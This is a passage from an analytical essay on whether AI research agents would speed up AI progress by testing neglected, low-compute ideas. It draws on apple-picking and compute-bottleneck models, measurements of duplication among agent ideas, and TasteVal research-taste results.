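If past ideas were delayed mostly by a lack of attention, others should still be waiting for the same reason, and some should take little compute to test, as rectified units and larger starting weights did. An AI workforce would test these ideas quickly, producing an early burst of progress. If there were 20 such ideas, each made training 1.2 times as efficient, and the gains multiplied, training would become 38 times as efficient. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, that is about 19 months of progress, and the workforce might make that progress in weeks.

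The stock of neglected ideas that are easy to test would then run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. According to the companion post, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, agents in March 2026 could advance optimisation problems by about a month of professional work before they stopped making progress. Each new generation of models reaches a little higher and gets another one-time gain. Neglected ideas would probably follow the same pattern. A forecaster who measured progress during a burst could easily mistake it for a lasting acceleration.

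If slow computers and small datasets caused most of the delay, extra labour gains little. By the rough estimate given earlier, more researchers could have saved two to four years out of about fifteen. Taken literally, this means extra labour could have sped up the arrival of deep networks by a factor of at most 15/11, or about 1.4. That limit corresponds to r = −2.2, well below every estimate that Forethought cites.

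That is too pessimistic as a guide to AI progress in general. The estimate considered one breakthrough and somewhat more human researchers, not an unlimited supply of AI ones. Before chips were fast enough for neural networks, researchers elsewhere in machine learning kept making progress on problems that existing chips handled well. A large AI workforce could likewise work on whatever the available compute allowed, making fast progress in some directions without advancing the ideas that need scale.

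If the amplification hypothesis is right, forecasts need a different correction, because headcount overstates effective labour. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked a model for 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, which makes a tenfold discount look less far-fetched. However, ideas repeat more readily than whole projects, and parallel agents converged much less when people gave them different starting points. Forecasters should at least avoid counting the hours that agents run, such as those reported by OpenAI, as hours of independent research.

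Even a modest loss from duplicated research could matter, because AI progress may be close to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would accelerate without outside help if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, which is probably an exaggeration. Spread over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, that gain comes to 9% a point. The 15% threshold assumes that doubling research effort doubles efficiency in the long run. If duplication made extra effort a fifth less effective, the threshold would rise to about 19%.

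These readings can all be partly right. Progress could come in a burst from ideas that take little compute to test, then slow down because the remaining ideas can't be tested until more compute is available. Herding could make both periods longer.

### Do forecasters model the direction of research?

None of the forecasts discussed here tracks how work is split between popular and neglected ideas, though a few include something related.

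*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how two earlier models divided research into many tasks, forecast what share AI could do, and converted the resulting labour and compute into progress. In those models, a task counted the same whether it improved a popular method or tested a forgotten one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses tasks, but with the assumption that a shortage of one kind holds back the rest. Choosing a research direction could be the kind in short supply if AI remained bad at it, although the model does not treat it separately.

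The AI Futures Model, which an influential group of forecasters published in December 2025, comes closer because it includes research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since measured one part of research taste in *TasteVal*. They gave models and human experts eight AI research problems, with a separate agent to write the code, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the formula, that is like raising K from 1 to 2.3, which would lift the ceiling from 32 to about 74. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

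When Jaffe and Sherburn put this rate into the AI Futures Model, using one forecaster's settings, the chance that improving taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. The tasks had clear scores and needed only one chip, and hiding the score roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tested. The problem was also fixed in advance, which matters more for neglected ideas. To get 88%, they had to assume that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments, which nobody has shown.

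A model also sorted 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so 40 chip-hours may be too little for invention. A rescued idea would not count as an invention on this scale, since somebody would already have published it.

The nearest thing to a model of direction is in an appendix by Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose that capability is

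C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until somebody adds compute. If most algorithmic progress were like this, a burst of AI research on a fixed stock of chips would soon stall.

They also suggest why progress may have looked like this so far. Companies expected compute to keep growing, so they developed algorithms that make good use of large training runs and had little reason to look for ones that work best in small runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look. Economists call such a response directed technical change, and Cunningham and colleagues list both it and research taste as topics for future work. On this account, the field may have neglected a whole class of ideas that take little compute to test,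 which would make the early burst more likely. But such algorithms could equally be rare, in which case the field has missed little.

### A small field then and a large one now

The kernel era is one case, from an academic field in which a few hundred people could set the fashion. AI research today has far more people and money, so it should leave fewer ideas completely untouched, even if the same share of work goes to the favourite. But a few companies now control most of the large experiments and compete to build similar products. Their chips and software suit the current kind of model, so an approach that needs different operations may run slowly and be dropped for reasons unrelated to its merits.

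Testing is now much faster, which is a strong reason to doubt that the long wait would happen again. AlexNet took two graphics cards five or six days to train in 2012. A single H100, the chip used in TasteVal, could in principle do the same calculations in under an hour. An idea that needed as much compute as AlexNet would no longer have to wait for hardware, and a student could try it in an afternoon.

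Ideas that need somewhat more compute could also be tested. A run by Opus 5.5 in TasteVal cost $282 on average, including up to 40 hours on the chip, so 1,000 attempts at neglected ideas would cost about $282,000. Giving the 50 most promising ideas 100 chips each for a week would add about $2.1 million at the same rental price. Large AI companies can easily afford this. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

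However, a small test is useful only if the agent runs it well and the idea's benefit is visible at that scale. Agents still tend to give up after an inconclusive first result, and 1,000 hasty failures could leave good ideas with a worse reputation than before. Ideas whose benefit appears only near the scale of the largest training runs still take a lot of compute to judge. They are in much the same position as deep networks were in 1998, except that the machines needed to test them now exist but are being used to train the next language model.
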